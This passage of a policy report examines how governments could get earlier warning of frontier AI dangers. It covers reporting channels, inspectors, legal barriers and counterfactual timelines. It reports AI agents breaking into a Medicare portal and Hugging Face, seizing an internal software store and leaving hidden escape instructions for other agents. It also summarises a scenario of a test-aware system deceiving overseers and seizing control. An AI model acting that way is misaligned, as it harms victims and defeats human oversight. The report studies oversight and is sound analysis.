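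The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A lab that planned to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 March, and to everyone else in May, could give the government access from 30 January. Because 30 days is a maximum, it could also wait until 26 February, or it could give no access at all. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

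Outside experts welcomed the order and quickly found gaps in it. Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, collected several of them:

- The order does not list the factors that determine whether a model is covered.
- The benchmark measures cyber skills, so a model with alarming knowledge of biology and ordinary hacking ability could fall outside the process.
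- The NSA is not told to look at models that a company never intends to release.
- Independent evaluators have no role in the benchmarking.
- Nothing sets out what a lab should do about a bad result before it passes the model on.

The treatment of internal models is the most serious gap for early warning. A lab can ask about any model under development, but the access period is counted back from a planned release, so it never begins if a company keeps its strongest system for its own researchers.

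Theo Bearman, one of the IAPS researchers, also thought the 30-day period might be too short. Independent evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time labs allowed them, and the government would also be using the model for its own defences during those 30 days.

### A framework few people have read

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. The White House then declined to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official confirmed that the White House would host a meeting with industry to discuss the framework but gave no details about its contents (WCBI, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

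Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Companies that know the standard can design their models and paperwork around it, while a smaller developer may discover it only after building something that fails it.

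CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, but it is harder to justify hiding which labs took the test, because a voluntary scheme depends partly on labs being embarrassed to decline. If customers, investors and Congress cannot find out that a lab declined, it loses only the government's goodwill.

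### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman published her proposal six weeks after the order, when relations were worse. On 12 June the government had forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of the same model with safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that did not work in general. Access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman, who now works at the research organisation GovAI, concluded that the government and the labs needed a permanent place to look at the same evidence, including secret evidence, before the next dispute.

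Her AI Threat Fusion Center would:

- run the daily exchange of classified and company-sensitive threat data, and control who receives it;
- combine the labs' technical findings with secret intelligence in assessments of risk;
- test frontier models using classified information;
- give labs one consistent channel for reporting malign or high-risk behaviour;
- judge whether releasing scientific data with both peaceful and military uses would be dangerous;
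- pass on warnings in a crisis.

She does not expect large numbers of lab employees to be cleared, and she thinks it neither realistic nor appropriate to spread secrets widely inside companies that employ many foreigners. The center would have a small core of cleared experts from both sides and would give one-time read-ins to people needed on a particular case. Tear lines, and rules that lower a document's classification after a set time, would allow information to reach everyone else. Lab staff could rotate through on loan, with the companies sharing the cost because government pay is so much lower, but an engineer on loan would still be unable to tell uncleared colleagues what needed fixing. The center would have its own secure rooms and classified computers, so labs would not have to build them.

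Hersman would let the labs report patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and the model's answers, findings about capabilities, and evidence that foreign actors were targeting or misusing their systems. The labs could also ask whether a piece of information was too dangerous to publish. They would not send proprietary information or logs that identify users.

This protects ordinary customers, but an analyst who matched an unnamed account's questions to a stalled foreign programme would want the account holder's name. The FBI could seek it from the lab with a warrant, or the lab could volunteer it if lives were in danger. Hersman doesn't say how the case would move from the center to the FBI, though any follow-up would depend on that step.

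The move would also have to comply with the firewall she wants, which would clearly bar the use of shared data for punitive regulatory or law-enforcement action and keep the center separate from domestic policing and foreign intelligence collection. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses what other agencies collect and follows written rules for information about Americans. Companies and government would govern the new center jointly.

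A firewall makes sense as protection for the lab that reports, but if it also protected the user, the center could identify a bioterrorist and be unable to tell the police. Even protection for the lab is hard to define. When the government made Anthropic withdraw two models, officials could say they were protecting the public, but the company lost nearly three weeks of business. A ban on "punitive" action might not have stopped the officials. Labs would want to know in advance whether a report could lead to a forced withdrawal, but if the government ruled that out, it might have to leave a dangerous model on sale.

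Hersman would start with biology because cyber defence already has working channels. Cyberattacks are common, it is clear how a model's skill could lead to one, and companies and agencies have exchanged at least unclassified warnings for years. Biological attacks are rare, there is no established channel between government and labs, and the intelligence that would help a lab is highly classified. She also thinks there is relative agreement that AI-enabled biological risk is coming. But because biological attacks are rare, the center would be difficult to judge. It might go a year without matching a user to a foreign programme, and nobody could tell whether there were no such users or the center had missed them.

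Hersman hoped officials would build the center as part of the partnerships that NSPM-11 ordered, starting with exercises in which government and lab staff rehearse a crisis. Allies would join later through a network of existing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, because a fully joint center would take too long to negotiate. But Hersman focuses on hostile people, and the center would need different experts to assess a model acting against its developer.

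### Whether the hub should be a spy agency or a testing agency

In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino ask the White House to use existing offices to handle reports about AI risk, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence combining them. CAISI would supply reports from companies and independent evaluators, and the director's office would add classified intelligence. The combined warnings would go to CISA, to the officials in charge of AI at federal agencies and to industry, each at a suitable level of classification.

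This would be quicker to set up than Hersman's center, but no lab staff would work there, so analysts would have to interpret technical reports without the people who wrote them. An analyst who reads that a model "completed 40% of an attack chain" needs to know whether it stopped there because it lacked skill or because the testers ran out of time. CAISI's staff could often answer that for models they had tested. They would first need access to internal models, which is why Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate new agreements that cover those models.

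The IAPS memo is more specific than the other two about what should happen after a warning. The director's office would list measurable signs that AI capabilities were approaching a dangerous level, and officials would tie each sign to a response agreed beforehand, such as tighter export controls or more money for automated cyber defence. If an incident passed a set level of severity, a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats would call in cleared experts from a reserve corps. Such a list would make an inspector or a hotline more useful, because the official who took the call would know which response it should trigger.

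Egan and colleagues would instead make CAISI the government's lead agency for AI risks, with $59.2 million a year. A working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council would turn CAISI's findings into policy. Egan and colleagues argue that testing American models shows what other countries and criminals will soon be able to do, because frontier capabilities reliably appear soon afterward in cheaper, foreign or freely downloadable models.

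Labs already know CAISI's testers. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2025 that CAISI and its British counterpart had found weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. An engineer is more likely to send an awkward result to someone who helped fix the last one than to an intelligence office. But CAISI has few staff, and its line of command was unsettled in late 2026. The intelligence director's office has much better access to secrets but much less experience of AI models. There is a strong case for reporting to that office if the priority is suspicious users and theft. CAISI is the better recipient for capability results and incidents inside the lab, provided it survives as an independent technical body.

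### Legal obstacles

A lab's lawyers may object to a report its safety team wants to send. Egan and colleagues cite an account of a frontier developer whose lawyers advised against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, because of possible liability and regulation.

Reporting a danger in writing can expose a company to liability, because the report proves that the company knew. If someone later uses the model to hurt people, the victims' lawyers will ask for the report and for records of what the company did next. Hersman proposes safe harbours, legal protections that would reduce liability for companies that share information in good faith. A sensible safe harbour would cover the act of sharing but leave the company responsible for the danger itself. Otherwise, a lab could report a serious flaw, release the model anyway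 and use the report as a defence.

**Export control.** American law restricts the transfer of technical information that could help someone make weapons. Sharing it with a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. Hersman warns that labs that pass on controlled findings can face civil penalties and criminal charges, which makes it safer for them to say nothing. The risk is probably small when an American employee briefs a federal official, and larger when the finding goes to a foreign colleague, another lab or the British institute. A formal body could decide who may receive what, but Hersman thinks Congress may need to change some of the rules.

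**Antitrust.** Competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other and agree on. If five labs compared biological test results, they might appear to be pooling information for their mutual benefit. If they then agreed to delay their strongest models, a court might see an agreement to restrict supply. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Hersman would extend this precedent by having labs send anonymised data to the center, where staff could combine it without the companies seeing one another's figures. A lab that reports only to the government faces little antitrust risk.

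The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal documents, including letters from companies. The act exempts classified material and confidential business information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision companies have not had to prove that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. But an agency may have to defend a refusal in court, so a lab cannot be certain when it sends a report that the report will stay confidential. A 2002 law protects information that companies voluntarily submit about the security of critical infrastructure. Such information is exempt from public records requests and cannot be used directly in civil lawsuits. Labs could use this law if the government accepted that their systems qualified. California's SB 53 exempts the reports it requires from the state's public records law.

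### A law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Hersman cites as a model, is the closest thing to a ready-made solution. It protects companies that share cyber threat information with the government or each other, including from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests. It also limits how regulators may use what they receive.

The protection depends on what a lab shares and with whom. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's methods, malicious software and the flaws it exploits. The three web addresses in the fake job offers would qualify, but a virology score or a user's conversations about pathogens would not. If a lab's own agent broke into another company, the law would probably protect sharing the technical traces of the attack, but not the lab's explanation of why the model did it. ExecutiveGov's *House OKs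 Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* describes the law as covering data shared with agencies such as the NSA and CISA. However, the protection from lawsuits mainly covers reports sent through the Department of Homeland Security's system, so a lab that wrote straight to the NSA could be less well protected.

Congress has also let the law lapse twice since its expiry date of 30 September 2025, briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026.

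Most legislators who have taken a position want a longer renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. The main obstacle in the Senate is Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee and insists that any long-term version include a free-speech provision (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). The House put a renewal to 2035 into its annual defence bill, with new definitions covering AI, and 35 business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate failed in July to open debate on its own version. After the midterm elections, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) judged the bill's future uncertain.

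A lapse would also weaken part of the June order. The order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle, which relies on companies to report them. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the administration had made clear the programme depends on the 2015 law, Federal News Network reported. A lab's lawyer approving a reporting arrangement in November 2026 can count on its main legal protection for only a few weeks.

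### When the news is bad for the company

Every federal channel described so far relies on labs to volunteer information, and labs have the least reason to volunteer the most important information. A lab loses little by reporting that a foreign service tried and failed to steal its model weights, but reporting that its new model helps amateurs with a biological weapon may prevent it from launching the model.

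Egan and colleagues give an example of candour backfiring. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when testers urged it to take initiative, often tried to contact the police or journalists about serious wrongdoing by users. Critics attacked the company because it had tested for this behaviour and published the results, though later tests found that several leading models from other developers sometimes did the same in similar situations. A rival would learn from this to keep quiet about such findings. Labs may have drawn a similar lesson about the government from the forced withdrawal of June 2026, whatever the merits of that decision.

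Egan and colleagues want the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing, to use if voluntary sharing breaks down. One possible tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law under which the president can order assessments of an industry and demand information for national defence. The government carried out 17 such assessments between 2018 and 2024. President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for AI developers relied on the act, and critics complained that he was stretching a defence law to regulate private companies in peacetime. The act's authority had lapsed when Egan and colleagues wrote.

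The usual objection to mandatory reporting is that it makes labs stop looking for dangerous results. A company can avoid having to report by not running a test, running a weaker version, leaving the model's safeguards on, or having lawyers direct the work so that the results are privileged. Government testing would suffer too, because CAISI depends on company engineers answering questions freely, and a company with a legal duty to report may send lawyers instead.

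A reporting duty could lead labs to test less, since it would add to the legal risk that concerned the developer whose lawyers advised against cooperation. But that company had no duty to cooperate, so legal concerns can discourage cooperation under a voluntary system too. Labs also have their own reasons to keep testing, including customers who ask for results and staff who joined because they worry about these dangers. How many tests they would drop is unknown, because no federal duty of this kind has lasted long enough to show it.

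A duty to test, which Egan and colleagues include in their plan, answers much of the objection. A lab that must run a given biological test before release gains nothing by not knowing the result. But officials have to specify the tests, and a list written this year would miss dangers that emerge next year. Duties triggered by events, such as the theft of weights or a model operating on someone else's computers, are easier to write. Others may discover these events, so a lab that hid them would risk being caught. Even then, a lab with poor monitoring would notice fewer incidents to report, which is a reason to require monitoring as well.

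Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents to federal investigators. Pilots can also send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to a programme that NASA has run since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, which protects pilots' identities because there are so many of them. With only about five frontier labs, a description of the model would often identify the company. An AI version would have to rely on the promise not to punish, and labs would believe that promise only after seeing the government keep it in a serious case.

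Employees can report risks to the government when their company will not. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a frightening test result usually doesn't involve any. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI employees told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's contracts required staff to notify it if they spoke to regulators. OpenAI released former employees from such agreements after a public outcry. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report a substantial danger to public safety or national security, but it had not advanced by that November. Such a law would also give labs more reason to report bad news themselves, because the government might otherwise hear it from someone else first.

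## How much earlier a government would be warned

A lab cannot report what it has not noticed, so even a well-protected reporting channel starts working only after someone at the company has seen a problem. Five things have to happen before a warning is of any use:

1. A sign exists. The danger leaves a trace, such as a log entry, a test score or a file in the wrong place.
2. The lab notices the sign.
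3. The liaison, inspector, hotline or inbox receives it.
4. Someone understands what it means.
5. It reaches a person who can act on it, for example by stopping a training run or warning a victim.

A liaison who hears only what staff choose to share can shorten the time a lab takes to report a problem, but not the time it takes to notice one. If a lab takes eight weeks to notice a break-in and four more to report it, a liaison can save at most four of the twelve weeks. A resident inspector with an account on the lab's systems can look for signs independently, and so might also help the lab's problems come to light sooner. Cleared staff help mainly when the signs are in a government's files rather than the lab's, as with a foreign plan to steal model weights.

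Warning a government several weeks earlier helps less if the warning still comes after the damage. For two incidents involving OpenAI in the summer of 2026, enough dates are public to work out how many days earlier a channel could have warned a government, and whether any of those days came before the damage.

### The Medicare portal

At about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, which is responsible for the national health insurance scheme, publishes spending figures on this website. OpenAI had set the agent a practice question about public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data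 from another health body, then got into the Medicare server, where it ran commands, read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July led the company to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs.

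| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | — |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 9 |

The whole chain took 92 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the better-known figure of 84 days, measured from 18 June (California time) to OpenAI's email to the agency.

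OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 a.m. to an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox, which often received hoaxes, once a day. Its staff read the message about 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began investigating the claim properly after the weekend. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Another four days passed before the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute knew.

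The email's wording may also have slowed the response. It described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified, much as an ordinary tip from a security researcher would. It also said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reports a later, fuller statement from OpenAI, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

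A good channel would have saved roughly 10 to 40 days, depending on whether OpenAI waited to finish checking the facts. OpenAI said it spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If that work really needed four weeks, a known contact in Canberra would have saved only the nine days that the warning spent inside the Australian government. If OpenAI had telephoned such a contact on 12 August with a provisional account, the prime minister's office could have known 38 days sooner. A good channel would not have prevented the break-in or shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, but Services Australia could have closed the hole earlier.

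High-level access did not replace such a channel. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, nine days before the email. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing the Guardian, notes that critics faulted the company for not raising the breach at that meeting. Perhaps nobody there knew what the security team had documented. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that OpenAI should have informed the affected organisations much earlier. A liaison needs to talk to the people who write the incident reports, since executives may learn of an incident after the liaison does.

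It is less obvious which government the liaison would have warned. Nearly all the proposals concern American officials, so the US government would have heard first on 12 August. The United States and Australia are Five Eyes partners, so an American agency could easily have called Canberra, but it might first have wanted its own account of how an American company's software had broken into an ally's website. There were also Australian state governments to warn, because OpenAI's review found that its agents had gone into the systems of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

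Australia had little of its own that could replace an American liaison. It had created an Office of AI only in July. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said the country had no federal oversight of AI models. She wanted AI companies to give the Office of AI regular updates on their evaluations, including the steps agents take to reach an answer.

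An inspector might have done better than a liaison, because the sign of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's logs from the first morning. OpenAI tied its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so its search took at most 23 days. If somebody had been running the same search at the same pace all summer, the breach would have turned up around 12 July, a month sooner. But no single official can read billions of runs, so the inspector would need software, and would probably have to borrow it and the computers to run it from the lab.

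### The Hugging Face attack

Here the signs were visible for weeks, and OpenAI's staff saw several of them. The agents were working in sealed test environments that could fetch software only through an internal store called Artifactory. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task found it could write files into Artifactory, and other agents soon began leaving each other messages there. On 26 May agents used the store to reach the internet. On 26 June they exploited an unknown flaw to take administrative control of it. On 4 July they overloaded it and caused an outage, after which OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw.

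A week later, on 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrative access to several of the company's clusters, according to OpenAI's technical report. The intrusion continued until 13 July.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 19 July an automatic alert led OpenAI to notice odd behaviour on its own systems, which seemed unrelated. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They called Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

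By then Hugging Face had reported the hack to the FBI, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The US government therefore knew of the attack before OpenAI knew its own agent was responsible. A liaison at OpenAI would have had nothing to tell Washington about it before 20 July.

A liaison could also have been useful for passing information from the government to OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in their evidence. If an FBI official had taken that name to a contact at OpenAI as soon as the hack became public, the company might have identified its agents up to four days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was already over, but the earlier notice might have prevented what happened on 19 July, when agents running on another internal model picked up keys and code that the earlier agents had left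 behind, regained control of Artifactory and got into OpenAI's own cloud systems.

An inspector would have had more time, either 46 days from when the agents first reached the internet until the attack, or seven days from the outage. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed the agents reaching the web in May. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. The first two links held, at least in part, but the fourth broke. Capable engineers saw what the agents were doing and did not conclude that other companies were at risk.

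An official is unlikely to understand Artifactory better than the engineers did, but has the advantage of a different job. An engineer facing an outage wants the service running again, while an inspector wants to know who caused it and where else they have been. A fixed rule would help more than insight. If labs had been required to call the government whenever an agent reached the internet from a sealed environment, somebody would have had to call in May without first working out what the event meant.

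It is hard to check independently how well an inspector would have done in those weeks, because the account of May and June, when a warning would have been most useful, comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

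### Incidents with fewer dates

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April, at least three months earlier. A liaison could have warned the government only once Anthropic's staff had noticed the break-ins, so the most time it could have saved is the period between then and the disclosure. Only an inspector, if anyone, could have discovered the break-ins sooner. Washington would have heard first, and if any of the victims were abroad, other governments would have depended on it to pass on the warning.

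An outsider can interpret a decision to pause a model much more easily than a log entry. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work using the family of internal models behind the Hugging Face attack, and on 25 July it stopped training the main one. An official who attended the company's safety meetings would have known of each decision within a day, about a month before OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August. The official would have needed no technical skill to understand that a lab doesn't abandon its most capable research model without a serious reason.

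In an older case, from April 2023, OpenAI's leaders told staff and the board that a hacker had got into the company. Some employees feared that China or another power was after its technology. The leaders believed that the intruder had no ties to a foreign government, judged that national security was not at stake, and did not tell the FBI, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), an article on a Hungarian business site. The story came out in July 2024. If the FBI learned of it from the press, a liaison would have told it about 15 months earlier. The leaders may have been right about the intruder, but an intelligence agency had far better means of checking.

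| Incident | Liaison or reporting channel | Inspector who can search logs | Cleared lab staff | Government told first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Roughly 10 to 40 days sooner | Perhaps another month | No difference | United States, then Australia |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Up to 4 days, after the attack | Up to 46 days before it | No difference | United States |
| Anthropic's breaches, 2026 | Only the time after staff noticed | Up to three months or more | No difference | United States |
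| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | Perhaps 15 months | Little more than a liaison | Possibly useful in judging who the intruder was | United States |

Clearances would have made no difference in the three cases where a lab's own agents caused the trouble, because no agency is known to have held secret information about those cases.

### The loss-of-control scenario

In all of these incidents, people regained control within days of understanding what had happened. Wasil and colleagues wrote their loss-of-control scenario about a case in which people do not. They offer it as a plausible story for testing the government's readiness and do not claim that events would follow it closely.

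In the scenario, a lab's newest AI system speeds up research about tenfold, compared with two- or threefold for its predecessor, and is close to being able to deceive its overseers. Tests also show that it can find flaws in the software that confines it and can tell when it is being tested. During ordinary work it sometimes takes steps towards deceiving people or hacking its data centre, but these look unmotivated. Otherwise it behaves like a helpful assistant, and even suggests ways to improve its own confinement. Its suggestions seem to work, though the scientists do not always understand why.

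The safety team asks managers to slow down or pause. The managers refuse because they want the system's help in solving the control problem before a less careful rival builds something similar. They hand it more and more of the research. A few days to a few months later, it far surpasses the best human scientists, and earlier versions of it have designed most of its safeguards. It gains the executives' trust with a series of breakthroughs, persuades them to give it more computing power, and then tries to seize control.

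Wasil and colleagues write that the government might detect this through interviews with employees, model evaluations, company reports, whistleblowers and monitoring of public forums. They don't list embedded auditors for this scenario and mention them only in the general recommendations at the end, so readers have to infer from the description of the job where an auditor would notice something.

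| Stage | What an auditor could see | Why the warning might go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs two to three times faster | The company's own productivity figures | It looks like commercial success |
| Research runs ten times faster | A sudden jump in the same figures | Officials give it lower priority than China and AI weapons |
| Tests for deception and escape | Alarming scores and a few odd incidents | The system may have recognised the tests, and the incidents look accidental |
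| Managers refuse a pause | The meeting, or an interview with a worried employee afterwards | The refusal breaks no rule |
| The system runs most experiments | Changes that no human has reviewed | The auditor cannot evaluate them either |

The refusal is the most useful moment for a warning. An auditor who hears of it doesn't have to trust the system's answers or the quality of the tests, and can explain it in one sentence to a senior official who knows nothing about machine learning. It also comes before the rapid acceleration begins, and Wasil and colleagues regard the time before that acceleration as the best time to intervene. The jump to tenfold speed comes before the refusal but needs more explaining.

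Without an auditor, the government in this story might learn nothing until it was too late, because the worried employees do not know whom to call. The potential gain in warning time is therefore larger than in any of the 2026 cases. How much of that time the government could use depends on how long the last phase lasts. Wasil and colleagues propose that the government halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. That is realistic if the phase lasts months, but difficult if it lasts a few days and officials spend the first day deciding who is responsible.

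### How a warning fails

Some events happen too fast for people to report them in time. The agents at Hugging Face gained broad control in less than 13 hours and did much of the work around midnight. Passing a warning from a lab to a liaison, then to an agency and then to the victim could easily have taken longer. Only automatic controls that stop a run would have worked at that speed. But the attack followed weeks of preparation in which the agents found one weakness after another, and warnings may be more valuable during that period than during the attack itself.

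A prelude is visible only if the system leaves evidence of it. The OpenAI agents left messages in a shared store, and The Straits Times' sources described notes with instructions for later agents on escaping the company's constraints. A system that understood how its overseers worked might leave no evidence. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, scientists fear they will be unable to rely on later test results because the system can tell when it is being evaluated. If a system behaved well only during tests, an embedded official could make the government less safe, because clean weekly reports would give it less reason to look elsewhere.

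Tests designed to find dangerous behaviour can also miss it. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal while answering a question about medical statistics, because it treated the website's restrictions as an obstacle. OpenAI was not testing its hacking skills, so an inspector who studied only cyber evaluations would have missed that run. Monitoring ordinary work would catch more, but The Straits Times' sources said OpenAI runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up.

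Staff can honestly misjudge a warning sign, as OpenAI's leaders may have done in 2023. They can also remove one without meaning to conceal anything. When OpenAI cleaned up after the outage on 4 July, it sensibly deleted the agents' messages to close an unauthorised channel. An inspector who arrived on 5 July would have needed a separate copy of the logs to read them. Deliberate hiding is harder to counter. A manager who wanted to keep a bad result from an inspector could discuss it only by telephone, or not order the test that would produce it, and the inspector would find out only if a colleague chose to speak up.

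The last failure is on the government's side. Services Australia received a true and fairly detailed warning and took five days to confirm it. Its staff were using the inbox as intended, but nobody had told them that a message might come from a company whose software had broken in. An official inside a lab could do no better if they lacked the expertise to tell a real danger from a noisy log, or were too junior to get a call returned by anyone who can order a halt.

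### Which dangers give enough notice

The arrangements work best for dangers that develop over weeks and that somebody already understands.

**Theft.** In a second scenario by Wasil and colleagues, intelligence agencies pick up signs that foreign states know about a powerful model and may be planning to steal it. The lab plans to pause development until it has adequate safeguards, but a foreign power gets the weights, probably with an insider's help. The lab doesn't have the government's intelligence, but if its head of security had a clearance and was briefed, they could restrict access to the weights the same day. The time gained could be as long as the thieves take to prepare. A warning after the theft is easier to produce but much less useful, because nobody can recall the copies.

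**Misuse.** In the third scenario, a company plans to publish a model's weights, although some of its scientists cannot rule out that users will get round the safeguards against biological weapons. Executives publish anyway, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way to do it. Monthly interviews with employees would have revealed the disagreement before publication, giving the government months of notice of the general risk, but not of the individual who downloads the model. When someone uses a lab's own service instead, the notice depends on how quickly staff can spot the account and match it with what an agency knows.

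If a model's capabilities grew slowly and it gradually took over more of a company's research, the change would show in weekly figures, and an inspector could report the trend long before any single test crossed a threshold. A liaison would hear about it too, though less often, because staff tend to talk freely about progress they are proud of. The difficulty is that the government official who receives these reports has to treat a productivity figure as a security matter.

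An official stationed at a lab gives the least extra warning when an AI system escapes suddenly or conceals what it can do. In a sudden escape, the official adds little to a good automatic alarm. When a system conceals its abilities, the official depends on the same tests and logs that have already misled the engineers.

An official at OpenAI or Anthropic also sees only that company and cannot warn the government about what people do with the freely downloadable models that come later.

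## Regulatory capture

An official who spends years inside one lab may come to see its problems the way its managers do. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. In the best-known account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The law professor James Kwak later described a subtler form, cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they admire its people and mix with them. These officials take no bribes and believe they are serving the public.

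### How a lab could win over its overseers

Labs hold most of the facts and employ most of the experts. Suppose an inspector notices that a new model scores twice as high as the last one on a test for deception. The engineers say the test is flawed, and they may be right. After ten such explanations, nine of them correct, the inspector will probably accept the eleventh without checking. Few people in government could offer a second opinion, and some of them are leaving. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) reported that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, planned to leave.

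Daily contact makes it socially harder to ask awkward questions. An inspector who objects too often may stop hearing about problems informally, and will still have to work alongside the people involved.

The prospect of a later job at a lab can also influence inspectors. Only about five frontier labs exist, they pay far more than the government, and they want exactly the skills that a good inspector acquires. Even an inspector who does no lab a favour could be influenced, if they try to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

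Secrecy can also lead to regulatory capture, because only companies that have seen the government's testing framework can tell officials that a threshold is impractical or a test unfair. Officials therefore hear only one side, and the rules could end up fitting the large labs' existing procedures without anyone planning it.

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy based on exaggerating AI's dangers, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration, so the accusation is partly a tactic in that dispute. Outsiders could normally test it by reading a proposed rule and working out which companies it would be expensive for, but they can't do that with an unpublished framework.

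Research on capture in AI policy is still young. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. But a company can do all four things without any official on its premises, so keeping inspectors out would not prevent them.

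Politicians can also distort an overseer's judgments. An administration may want a lab's models to fail a test because it dislikes the lab, or want every lab's models to pass because it wants to beat China. In either case, the technical office running the tests serves whoever can remove its director.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking tubes had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless lining that had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, its core would probably have melted. The damage had probably developed over several years, even though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors permanently stationed at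 the plant.

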